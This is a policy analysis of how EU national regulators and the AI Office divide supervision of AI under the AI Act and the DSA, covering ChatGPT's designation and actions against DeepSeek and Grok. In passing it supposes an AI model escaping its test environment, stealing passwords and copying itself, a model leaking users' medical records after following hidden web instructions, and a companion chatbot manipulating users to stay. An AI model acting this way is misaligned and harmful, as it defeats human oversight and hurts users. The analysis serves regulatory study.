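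The argument from speed was stronger in 2023, when no other European authority had comparable powers over a chatbot. Since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to order interim measures. A data protection authority remains useful if the AI Office hesitates or if the emergency concerns personal data. An AI assistant might, for example, start sending its users' medical records to strangers because its model follows instructions hidden in web pages. A data protection authority with jurisdiction could then stop the assistant within days, on the right legal ground, while the AI Office investigates why the model follows those instructions.

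## What do consumer, competition and media regulators bring?

Unlike data protection authorities, consumer, competition and media regulators can act on problems that don't involve personal data. A consumer authority can act on a false advertisement, a competition authority on an abuse of market power, and a media regulator on the way an online service treats children or handles an election. Most of this work affects frontier models only indirectly. The main exception is under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires OpenAI to assess the risks ChatGPT poses to society.

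### Consumer authorities

France's proposed AI Act coordinator is the consumer and anti-fraud directorate (DGCCRF), whose inspectors' work ranges from food labels to online shops. Latvia's proposed lead, the Consumer Rights Protection Centre, also checks the safety of goods such as toys and electrical appliances, so it already does the kind of product supervision the AI Act is modelled on.

Under the DSA, the Netherlands made its Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) the national coordinator. Denmark first chose its Competition and Consumer Authority, as listed in the German think tank SNV's *Overview* (2024), but by March 2025 it had moved the role to its Agency for Digital Government.

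Consumer inspectors make test purchases, visit premises and read complaints. They also carry out sweeps, in which authorities in many countries check the same kind of website for the same faults at about the same time. In a sweep reported in January 2023, they checked 399 online shops and found manipulative design, such as fake countdown timers, on 148 of them.

These regulators settle many cases without a long dispute over a fine. The company promises to change its terms or website, and the authority closes the case, as Italy's competition authority did with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Settling can still be slow. Talks with TikTok about hidden advertising and the protection of children lasted from early 2021 to June 2022.

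### What a fraud investigator would notice

If the DGCCRF, France's consumer protection authority, inspected a chatbot built on a frontier model, its inspectors would try to cancel a subscription, look for unlabelled advertising in the answers, and compare the company's promises with what the chatbot does. They might find a companion character that pleads with users not to log off. Complaints about scams could also show that fraudsters were using a particular model, which would be worth reporting to the AI Office.

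These regulators would probably not notice that a general-purpose AI model can find unknown flaws in banking software, because no customer would complain. Attackers who use the model this way get what they paid for, and their victims are not customers.

Consumer authorities have one indirect way to address a model's safety. Under the EU directive on unfair commercial practices, a company can mislead consumers by advertising that it follows a code of conduct and then breaking a firm, verifiable commitment in that code. This could apply to a model maker that advertises its compliance with the AI Act's code of practice but skips the tests it promised. The authority can require a company to prove its factual claims, so it might see the test results. But it would have to show that the advertised claim was likely to affect customers' decisions, and the company could comply by removing it.

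Another difficulty is that the DGCCRF is part of a ministry. *Digital Services Coordinators and other competent authorities in the Digital Services Act* (Van Cleynenbreugel and Mattioli) points out that the DSA requires every authority that enforces it, not only the coordinator, to be fully independent. The French bill it describes gave the DGCCRF part of that enforcement work. The same doubt about independence arises under the AI Act, both for the DGCCRF and for the ministries that lead in Hungary and Ireland.

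### Competition authorities

Competition investigators know how to search offices and read internal email, which would help if a model maker had hidden a bad test result. Competition authorities also have economists who can judge whether a cloud company's stake in an AI developer shuts out rivals.

The goal of protecting competition can conflict with caution, however. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to delay a product, so an agreement among AI companies to hold back a dangerous model might look like a cartel. An authority can choose to allow such cooperation. In 2022 the ACM let Shell and TotalEnergies work together on storing carbon dioxide under the North Sea, because the climate benefit outweighed the loss of competition. A similar opinion allowing cooperation on safety testing would contribute to frontier safety, and the ACM could give it without any power over models.

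### How media regulators work

France's Arcom, Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán and Italy's AGCOM all have experience supervising broadcasters. AGCOM also regulates telecoms. In France, Arcom shares DSA enforcement with the DGCCRF and the data protection authority, while Italy gave AGCOM sole responsibility for it.

A broadcasting regulator can watch a programme and decide whether it broke the rules. Nobody can review every post on a service that carries millions a day, and a state authority that judged lawful posts one by one would threaten free speech. The DSA therefore directs regulators to the provider's procedures and the service's overall effect on the public. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains that a single illegal post is a moderation matter, while the DSA's risk rules cover whether a service's ranking, advertising and design combine to spread such material at scale. In late 2025, Coimisiún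 na Meán opened investigations into X, TikTok and LinkedIn over how users could report content or challenge the companies' decisions.

This method suits chatbots quite well. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer proves little. A regulator learns more by asking how the company finds and corrects bad answers. However, officials may come to accept good paperwork as proof of safety. National coordinators sit on the European Board for Digital Services, which reports every year on the most prominent risks and the measures against them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first report for being largely a descriptive compilation. The second report, published in July (European Board for Digital Services, 2026), gives particular attention to minors, a subject media regulators know well.

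Regulators can reduce that danger by checking outcomes as well as paperwork. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risks from illegal products, based partly on test purchases. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the fine came almost exactly two years after Temu's designation.

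### How ChatGPT became a search engine

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, well above the DSA's threshold. Euronews noted that the figure excludes ChatGPT users who did not use search.

The Commission took ten more months to act, partly because it was unclear which legal category fit a chatbot that writes much of its own content. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source who compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send users to websites. The source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

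On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, based on the 159.1 million monthly users of its search function. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were in that category before. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September.

Tobias Mast, a media law researcher, considers the classification defensible. Mast (2026) points out in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that the DSA lets a search engine present results in any format, which can include a written answer. He expects other chatbots with search functions to be classified the same way once they have enough users. The alternative was to classify ChatGPT as an online platform, like a social network. Stan argues that this would have treated the model's output as other people's material, for which platforms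 have limited liability.

The additional duties start four months after OpenAI received notice of the decision, which the Commission puts at January 2027:

- **Risk assessment.** OpenAI must examine the systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of its service, at least once a year and before it introduces a function likely to have a critical impact on them.
- **Mitigation.** It must take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds.
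- **Audit.** An independent auditor, whom OpenAI chooses, must check its compliance every year.
- **Data access.** It must give approved researchers the data they need to study systemic risks in the EU.

OpenAI must also publish a register of its advertisements and, where it uses recommender systems, offer one option that does not rely on profiling. These rules were written for feeds and ranked lists and fit conversations poorly. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, suggests that switching off ChatGPT's memory and using a temporary chat might meet the requirement for an option without profiling. But a user can reveal an illness or a political opinion within a single session, and the chatbot will use it in later answers.

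Yearly risk assessments may also be a poor fit for AI services. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), a law firm's commentary, observes that these services change quickly through model updates and that companies have little guidance on assessing such changes. If each new model counts as a critical change, OpenAI will have to assess its risks several times a year. Otherwise, an assessment could describe a model that users no longer have.

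### Does the designation cover the conversation?

The Commission's announcement names ChatGPT as a whole and calls it a "hybrid service", but the user count behind the designation covers only search. In Stan's example of the possible gap, a request for the names of the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the DSA could cover ChatGPT's chat function, because OpenAI must assess its service and "related systems", and the chat function could be one of them. The precedents give this reading less support. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages, and WhatsApp only for its public channels.

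Those boundaries are easy to see, however, because a private message and a public channel are different parts of an app. ChatGPT, by contrast, decides when to search the web, often halfway through a conversation. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a finding that it searches for 46% of queries. The broader reading therefore seems better, since a company can hardly assess the risks of an answer while ignoring the part that came from the model's own weights. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service, but no public answer was known by early December 2026.

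A designation limited to search would not cover most frontier risk, because a model can help a user write malicious code without searching for anything.

Lorente and Gardhouse would treat ChatGPT as a platform as well as a search engine. Paying users can build custom versions of ChatGPT and publish them for others, which looks much like a platform for user-made content. However, OpenAI has not published how many people use the custom versions.

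### What is left to Ireland

OpenAI has its main EU establishment in Dublin, so Coimisiún na Meán is the DSA coordinator for ChatGPT. The Commission alone enforces the DSA's additional duties, but the Irish regulator can enforce the general rules, such as those on clear terms of use and transparency reports, unless the Commission has opened a case on the same infringement.

The most useful job of Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, may be deciding which researchers get data. A researcher who wants internal data on, for example, how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice needs approval from Coimisiún na Meán, which then sends OpenAI the formal request. The regulator could become a bottleneck, since Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 very large services on SNV's list even before ChatGPT joined them. Coimisiún na Meán also receives OpenAI's risk assessments and audit reports.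 OpenAI has up to three months after receiving the audit to publish these, so the public will probably have to wait until early 2028 for the first ones.

Digital Services Coordinators outside Ireland have less to do. In October 2025 Italy's newspaper publishers complained to AGCOM, the Italian coordinator, that Google's AI summaries were taking readers away from news sites. Because Google has its EU base in Ireland, AGCOM could pass the complaint on but not decide it.

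### Two risk assessments for one model

The model behind ChatGPT is also subject to the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Both laws use the term "systemic risk", but they require the company to look for different things.

| | DSA | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The service, including how people use it | The model, wherever it is used |
| Trigger | 45 million monthly EU users, and designation | Presumed above 10^25 training operations, or by designation |
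| Typical risks | Illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and health | Help with weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Main evidence | Data on users and content, tests of safeguards | Model evaluations, including adversarial testing |
| Outside check | Yearly independent audit, approved researchers | AI Office, which can test the model itself |
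| Publication | Risk and audit reports, with confidential parts removed | Not required by Article 55 |
| Highest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. A chatbot can give voters the wrong election date without such capabilities. The DSA covers that error if it happens often enough to affect an election, but the AI Act's model rules probably do not. The same is true of a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user's delusions. Law professor Marco Bassini writes in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* (Il Sole 24 Ore) that the Commission could now require emergency mechanisms in the app for users at immediate risk.

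Help with weapons could fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). Lorente and Gardhouse count instructions for building weapons among the DSA's illegal-content risks, and help with designing biological threats among its risks to public security. But the DSA does not prescribe how to measure a model's ability to give such help, so a company could report that its filters block most requests without testing what the model can do when they fail. Loss of control has no clear counterpart in the DSA's list of risks, and a model that escapes from a laboratory's test environment may never have been part of a public service.

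A recital in the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate work. When a model is embedded in a designated very large service, the company is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties through its DSA risk management, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Loss of control is such a risk, so the exception should almost always apply to frontier models. If the presumption were read broadly, a company could respond to questions about its model with a report that covers only its app.

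OpenAI's models in ChatGPT fall under both regimes, as do Google's models in the AI summaries of Google Search. The Commission did not designate the Claude app when it designated ChatGPT, so Anthropic's Claude models fall under only the AI Act's regime unless they are built into a designated service.

If both assessments found that a model gives useful help to someone trying to alter a virus, OpenAI could add a filter to ChatGPT that blocks those conversations, and that might satisfy the DSA. Other companies could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, where the filter does not apply and only the AI Act's duties cover the model.

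## What does a new AI agency or a cybersecurity agency bring?

The regulators discussed so far all had another main job before AI arrived. Spain, Poland and Malta instead chose bodies created for AI or digital technology. Ireland plans a national office to coordinate its existing regulators, and Italy picked its cybersecurity agency. A new agency can recruit for AI from the start and has no older task competing for its attention. But it also has no older powers to rely on, and more than three years after it was set up, Spain's agency still cannot fine anyone.

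### Spain's agency and its missing law

The statute of the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency (AESIA) took effect on 3 September 2023 (Ministerio de Hacienda, *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto*, 2023), nine months before the EU adopted the AI Act. The agency started work in June 2024, a week after the government appointed its director general (Teinteresa, *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2024). Its offices are in A Coruña, far from Madrid, but it is attached to the digital ministry (AESIA, *Información Institucional*).

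Most of AESIA's known work is advice and training. In a review of its first year, the agency counted more than 100 events (AESIA, 2025). By then it had about 30 staff, had opened a mailbox for questions from the public, and was watching the Spanish market for banned AI systems. The review lists no inspections, orders or fines. The agency later published guides to complying with the Act, which the government's open-data portal presented in February 2026 (datos.gob.es, 2026). In September it advised officials from Poland and Lithuania, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026).

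Under Spanish law, AESIA can fine companies only after an act of parliament defines the offences and penalties, as the digital ministry's press note *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) explains. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) states instead that AESIA has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. That date probably comes from the AI Act, whose provisions on national fines began to apply then, but those provisions leave each member state to write its own penalty rules.

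The Spanish government approved a first draft of those rules on 11 March 2025 and sent the final bill to parliament on 26 May 2026, almost ten months after the EU deadline for designating authorities. Amendments could be proposed in the lower house until 30 June. As of early December, there were no public reports that the bill had passed or that AESIA had issued a fine.

### What the Spanish bill would give AESIA

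Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), the text of the bill, divides the work among several authorities:

| Authority | Banned practices | Main high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA | Harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, reading emotions at work or school | Critical infrastructure, education, employment, most essential services |
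| Data protection authorities | Scraping faces to build databases, sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data | Most biometric identification, migration and borders |
| General Council of the Judiciary | Predicting crime by profiling, live facial recognition by police in public | Policing and courts |
| Financial and insurance supervisors | None | Credit scoring, life and health insurance |

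The preamble to Spain's AI bill calls the country's supervision system decentralised. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), which maps 30 European countries, is therefore misleading when it treats Spain as the most prominent of the minority that concentrate supervision in one body. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a special position because it fills gaps in the system. It enforces the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes, runs the single complaints desk, and takes over from any product-safety authority that reports lacking the means to supervise AI.

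New bans also go to AESIA unless the government names another authority. The bill allocates only the eight original bans, so AESIA would by default enforce the ban on sexual deepfakes that took effect in December 2026. AESIA could then act against a Spanish company that builds a sexual deepfake app on someone else's model, but not against a model maker over its own chatbot, which only the AI Office can police.

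The bill gives AESIA almost no role in supervising the models themselves. The preamble excludes offences that only the European Commission supervises, and gives general-purpose models as the example. Article 3 still lists the providers of such models among the companies the law covers. This is probably a drafting error, and EU law would override any Spanish attempt to supervise them under the AI Act.

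The bill comes closest to addressing frontier risk in its provision for exceptional cases. After a serious incident involving an AI system, AESIA could propose or coordinate emergency measures with the other Spanish authorities and the Commission. If an AI agent disrupted Spanish hospitals, for example, AESIA could bring together the health, security and data protection authorities, but it would depend on each of them to use its own powers.

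Fines under the bill reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. A company gets 25% off for admitting the offence and another 25% off for paying early. For minor offences, a company that admits and corrects the fault receives only an unpublished warning. These rules would probably lead to many quick settlements and few court rulings on what the Act means.

### An agency that others can borrow from

The Spanish government expected the new system to cost nothing extra, because other authorities could turn to AESIA for the more technical parts of supervision. The Spanish data protection authority argued that this breached Article 70(3) of the AI Act, which requires states to give their authorities adequate money and enough permanent expert staff (AEPD, 2026). It said that engineers borrowed from AESIA would not help with complaints, inspections or product recalls, and estimated that its own new unit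 would cost about €3 million.

It also saw a threat to its independence. A data protection authority that relies on experts from an agency attached to a ministry may find it harder to investigate that ministry. The final bill partly addresses this objection by freeing the data protection authority from oversight by the ministry's AI directorate when the authority assesses immigration or asylum systems before use. But the bill still lets AESIA give technical help to other authorities, so a small agency could end up supporting much of the country's AI supervision.

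### Poland, Malta and Ireland

Poland plans to make a new Commission on Development and Safety of AI both its market surveillance authority and its single point of contact. In the government's 2025 drafts, the commission was a board with a chair, deputies and members from the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators. Spain keeps its sectoral regulators outside its AI agency, whereas this design would give some of them a vote inside it. That should make it easier to notice when the same model causes problems in banking and telecoms, but members with another full-time job may have little time for AI.

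According to the Future of Life Institute, the Polish bill still needed the upper house's approval in June 2026, so the commission did not yet exist more than ten months after the EU deadline.

Malta founded its Digital Innovation Authority in 2018, when the government hoped to attract blockchain companies. The authority first certified blockchain software for companies that asked for it, and later added a voluntary scheme for AI. It is now the lead market surveillance authority, the contact point and a notifying authority under the AI Act. Unlike most other lead authorities, it had examined software before the Act existed. Voluntary certification is poor preparation for enforcement, however, because companies that are hiding problems do not apply for it.

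Ireland's planned National AI Office would coordinate the country's 15 regulators. It would not need specialists in medicines or banking, because the regulators already have them. It would mainly decide which regulator handles a case and represent all 15 in Brussels.

That job matters more in Ireland than in most countries. Many large technology companies have their EU base there, and the AI Office must pass reports of serious incidents with the systems it supervises to the provider's home country. Irish officials will therefore hear about many incidents that happened elsewhere. A well-run Irish office could notice patterns in those reports. The reports could also pile up there, as complaints about large platforms have at Ireland's data protection authority.

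### Italy's cybersecurity agency

Italy's Law 132/2025 took effect on 10 October 2025. It made the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) the market surveillance authority and single point of contact. ACN is the only cybersecurity agency in the EU that leads on the AI Act. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which modernises public services, became the notifying authority. The Bank of Italy and the securities and insurance regulators supervise AI in their own sectors.

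Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, was set up in 2021. It runs the national incident response team and enforces the NIS2 Directive. Hospitals, energy companies and other organisations covered by the directive must report serious cyber incidents to it, and its staff help victims find out how the attackers got in.

This work is closely related to one frontier risk, cyber offence. If attackers used a general-purpose model to find flaws in Italian hospital software and broke into a dozen hospitals in one night, a telecoms regulator would probably learn of it from the news. ACN would receive the hospitals' reports, and its analysts could look for signs that an AI model wrote the attack code or chose the targets. It could then send the AI Office evidence of what the model can do in practice, which is hard to get from laboratory tests.

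The evidence would often be incomplete, because attack code rarely shows which model wrote it. Under the AI Act, ACN could not make the model's developer hand over its logs, so it would have to rely on the company's cooperation, the AI Office or the police.

ACN's experience also helps with part of the loss of control problem. An AI agent that escapes from its test environment, steals passwords and copies itself to other servers behaves much like an intruder, and ACN's staff know how to detect intruders and isolate the affected machines. They know less about why a model would behave this way or how to test for it before release, which are questions for machine-learning researchers.

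ACN would need biologists and chemists to assess whether a model helps people make weapons, and a cybersecurity agency has little reason to employ them. It would also lack the expertise to assess manipulation, because a chatbot can persuade a lonely user to keep paying without any technical fault.

The same gap affects ACN's ordinary AI Act work. From December 2027, most high-risk cases will concern people whom a system has treated unfairly, such as job applicants or students. A cybersecurity agency usually checks whether someone has broken into a system, but a secure recruitment tool can still be biased.

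Habits of secrecy could also cause trouble. Security agencies keep vulnerabilities confidential until someone has fixed them, whereas product-safety authorities warn the public quickly. Either approach could be right for a dangerous AI system. If users can protect themselves by no longer using the product, ACN should tell them at once, but publicly describing how to bypass a model's safeguards would mostly help attackers.

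### What Article 70(1) requires

Article 70(1) of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must avoid anything incompatible with their duties. It does not specify who may appoint or dismiss an authority's head, and it does not expressly forbid ministers from giving the authority instructions.

The GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA) have stricter independence rules than the AI Act. Both require "complete independence" and forbid the authorities they cover to take instructions from anyone. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled that the requirement of "complete independence" barred Germany from putting data protection authorities under state supervision. The AI Act leaves out the word "complete", so the legislature probably meant to give member states more freedom. That fits the origin of market surveillance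 in product law, where many authorities that check toys or machines are part of a ministry.

A government's greater freedom still has limits. A minister who ordered an authority to drop a case against a favoured company would clearly breach Article 70(1). It is less clear whether a state breaches it merely by creating the opportunity for such interference. One reading is that the article concerns conduct, so there is no breach until someone interferes. Critics can reply that interference is usually invisible, since officials who want to keep their jobs may do what the government wants without being ordered to. The first reading is closer to the text, but the critics' view is a better guide to designing an authority.

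Article 74(8) removes most of the doubt for high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections, because it requires supervisors to be as independent as data protection authorities.

### The Italian dispute

Critics of Italy's choice pointed out that both agencies answer to the government. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss the head of ACN, and has overall responsibility for cybersecurity policy. The government also supervises AgID. ACN's first director left in March 2023, less than two years after taking office, reportedly because he had lost the government's confidence. In March 2024 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to parliament and the government that it had the expertise and independence to do the job.

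In November 2024, the European Commission commented on the Italian bill, reminding Italy that authorities supervising AI in the four sensitive areas must be as independent as data protection authorities. This was narrower than the critics' objection. The Commission did not rule that a government agency can never be a market surveillance authority, and its comment did not concern recruitment tools or chatbots.

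Italy kept both agencies. The government argued that ACN and AgID already had the necessary expertise, and that the AI Act requires authorities to act independently but does not require an independent authority like the Garante. That is a defensible reading of Article 70(1), but it does not answer the Commission's point, because Article 74(8) concerns the authority's legal status as well as its conduct. If ACN alone supervised police AI when the high-risk rules start, Italy would probably be in breach.

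Expertise is a better argument for ACN than for AgID, whose main task is to help public bodies adopt digital technology. An agency that wants public services to use more AI has some reason not to be too strict with the organisations it approves to assess high-risk systems.

### A minister as supervisor

In Hungary, Government Decree 344/2025 made the Minister for Enterprise Development both market surveillance authority and single point of contact, so a politician makes enforcement decisions without a separate authority in between. The minister's main job is to help businesses grow, and a fine or a recall can hurt the companies that the ministry supports.

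A minister can still comply with Article 70(1) if career officials decide the cases and the minister stays out of them, but outsiders would have to trust that this was happening. In Hungary they have some reason for doubt, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the country had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early.

Hungary also has few outside checks. The Future of Life Institute counts only one Hungarian body, the data protection authority, on the Commission's list of fundamental-rights authorities, compared with five for Italy and 20 for Spain. Ireland's enterprise minister has a similar conflict of interest, but the government presented that arrangement as temporary.

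### Spain's promise of independence

Spain's bill is unusually open about the weakness of the country's own agency, AESIA. Within six months of the law taking effect, the government must propose rules that would free AESIA from instructions, give its directors fixed terms, and limit the grounds for dismissing them. The bill would also make AESIA the supervisor of high-risk AI used to influence elections, but only once those rules take effect. The bill evidently treats the present AESIA as not meeting the conditions of Article 74(8).

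The preamble describes six months as the deadline for reforming the agency, but the binding provision only requires the government to start the process by then. Parliament could then take years over the reform.

Spain's digital ministry both promotes AI and oversees AESIA, the agency that supervises it. The ministry's press note praises Spain's AI factories and ALIA, a publicly funded Spanish-language model. If a Spanish company built a recruitment tool on ALIA, AESIA would have to investigate a product based on a model that its parent ministry advertises. AESIA might do so fairly, but the company's competitors would have good reason to ask whether it had.

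This matters less for frontier models, which no national body supervises under the AI Act, but it could still affect whether a country asks the AI Office to act. A contact point under a minister who is courting a model maker may delay sending a complaint to the AI Office on the grounds that it needs more study.

### Does a new agency build a specialist culture?

People who work on AI every day should get better at it than people who handle AI between radio licences and parcel complaints. The counterargument is that a new agency spends its first years finding offices and staff while the technology moves on. The dates allow a rough test:

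| Body | Start | AI Act role in national law |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA, Spain | Statute in September 2023, work from June 2024 | Fining powers pending in 2026 |
| Commission on Development and Safety of AI, Poland | Not yet created in June 2026 | Lower house vote in June 2026 |
| National AI Office, Ireland | Planned for August 2026 | 15 existing bodies designated in 2025 |
| Digital Innovation Authority, Malta | 2018 | Designated by June 2026 |
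| ACN, Italy | 2021 | October 2025 |
| Enterprise minister, Hungary | Existing office | Decree of 2025 |

The new bodies are slower, but their newness explains less of the delay than the table suggests. Spain's data protection authority is decades old, and it is waiting for the same bill before it can impose fines under the AI Act. Germany's telecoms regulator had existed for 28 years when it received its AI powers, almost a year late. Slow national lawmaking caused much of the delay, and it affected old and new authorities alike.

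An authority's age matters more while it waits for new powers, because an older authority can already act under existing law. Spain's data protection authority can investigate a chatbot under the GDPR today, and ACN can act under NIS2 when an AI agent breaks into a hospital network. AESIA has no comparable law to use. If a manipulative chatbot appeared on the Spanish market tomorrow, AESIA could study it and publish a warning, but other regulators would have to impose any fine.

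The evidence that a specialist culture helps is stronger for advice than for enforcement. Officials from other countries travel to A Coruña to learn from AESIA, which suggests that its early start was useful. AESIA also reports in its 2025 review that Spain had the maximum number of participants in about 20 AI Office working groups, including groups on good practice for general-purpose AI. This is the agency's own account, and attendance does not prove influence, but such groups are among the few places where a national specialist can affect the rules for frontier models.

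However, a culture of advice can be hard to change. An agency whose first staff spent two years giving talks and answering companies' questions may find it awkward to search those companies' offices. Its leaders also influence its culture. In September 2026, AESIA's director general rejected the idea that AI was out of control and called for more transparency and responsibility, according to Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026). That is a reasonable position for a public official, but it is little evidence of how the agency would react to a serious warning about a model.

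The AI Office can appoint investigators from national authorities if those authorities agree, and both kinds of agency may be most useful in this role. ACN could lend specialists in tracing intruders to a case about an escaped AI agent. AESIA could lend experts on the AI Act, but they would come from the same small staff that the Spanish bill expects to help everyone else.

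## What happened when several authorities acted against the same chatbot?

Since January 2025, authorities with different mandates have twice acted against the same chatbot. The first was DeepSeek, whose Chinese maker has no office in the EU. The second was Grok, which the American company xAI built and Elon Musk's social network X offers to its users. These cases are the closest Europe has come to an experiment comparing mandates, but the comparison is rough because the authorities could see what others had already done, the companies faced pressure from several sides at once, and private talks are missing from the record. The dates of the authorities' first steps are therefore much better evidence than any claim about which authority caused a change.

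### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app topped Apple's US download chart. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

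DeepSeek's legal argument was weak, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. But the company risked little by making it, since it had no Italian office to search. The website stayed reachable from Italy. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights under a free licence, so anyone could download the model and run it without sending the company any data. OpenAI had responded to a similar order in 2023 by blocking access from Italy and negotiating its return. As far as is publicly known, the Garante has neither lifted the DeepSeek order nor fined the company.

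Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened its own case on 16 June 2025. It objected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that the chatbot can invent facts. Under consumer law, leaving out information that customers need can be a misleading practice. This time DeepSeek negotiated and offered clearer warnings, including in Italian. In early January 2026, the authority announced that it had made the offer binding and closed the case without a fine.

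For several months, one Italian authority was telling DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data while another was discussing how to word warnings for the Italians who used it. Both acted within their powers, but DeepSeek could reasonably have been unsure whether Italy wanted the chatbot improved or withdrawn. The consumer case probably succeeded because it required little of DeepSeek. Warnings are easy to add, whereas keeping Italians' data out of China would have meant rebuilding the service.

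### Berlin goes to the app stores

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected to DeepSeek's transfer of German users' data to China. The GDPR allows such transfers only if the data stays as well protected there as in the EU, and Kamp concluded that DeepSeek had not shown this. On 6 May 2025 her office asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German stores or make the transfers lawful. DeepSeek did neither, and on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA.

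Reporting DeepSeek to the app stores was clever because Apple and Google have offices in Europe and DeepSeek does not. But an Article 16 report is only a notice, which any user can send, and the store must examine it and decide whether to remove the app. A store risks liability if it keeps an app that a careful reader would recognise as illegal without detailed legal analysis, and a dispute about data transfers to China is not that obvious. Neither company is publicly known to have removed the app.

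Other countries mostly issued warnings. The Dutch data protection authority urged caution about DeepSeek on 3 February 2025, and the Irish authority had already sent the company questions. The Czech Republic went further in July, when its cybersecurity agency warned about the chatbot and the government barred state bodies, but not private users, from using it.

### Grok and the Irish data protection authority

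The Garante could not act against X as freely as it had against DeepSeek, because X has its main EU establishment in Dublin. Under the lead-authority rule, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) therefore leads cross-border cases against X. Other authorities can act alone only in an emergency, and for at most three months.

The DPC went to court in 2024 over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and opened a formal inquiry into that training in April 2025. It opened a second inquiry on 17 February 2026 into sexualised images Grok had made of real people, including children. By early December, neither inquiry was publicly known to have produced a decision.

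The DPC got quicker results by asking. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a November 2026 POLITICO report, says that X had been training models on information its AI agent, Grok Bot, collected about third parties who were not necessarily aware of it. The DPC asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, describes similar talks with several unnamed global technology companies. Some had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could read, but committed to the DPC not to. The DPC calls such training incompatible with the GDPR. It announces no penalties but says it will take further action "where necessary". The DPC is praising its own work here, although the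 report about X supports its account.

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) shows the same preference. It describes how the Commission supervised AI from 2021 to 2025, and has sections on the benefits of the Commission's supervision model and on good engagement.

### The sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs by typing a short request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 resulting images that were child sexual abuse material. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* dates the start of the scandal to January 2026, so 1 January is a reasonable date from which to measure how quickly the authorities acted, though it slightly favours them because users could already make these images in late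 2025.

**Paris.** Two French members of parliament alerted prosecutors on 2 January. itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reports that the prosecutors added the images to an existing investigation of X, and that the offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. On 3 February police searched X's Paris office together with Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

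Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May, investigating judges took over the case, and the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and the companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant with the same legal effect as formal investigation. Musk had earlier called the case politically motivated. In late August, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was still calling for the suspects to be placed under formal investigation, in a book described in Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026). By December, the judges were not publicly known to have done so.

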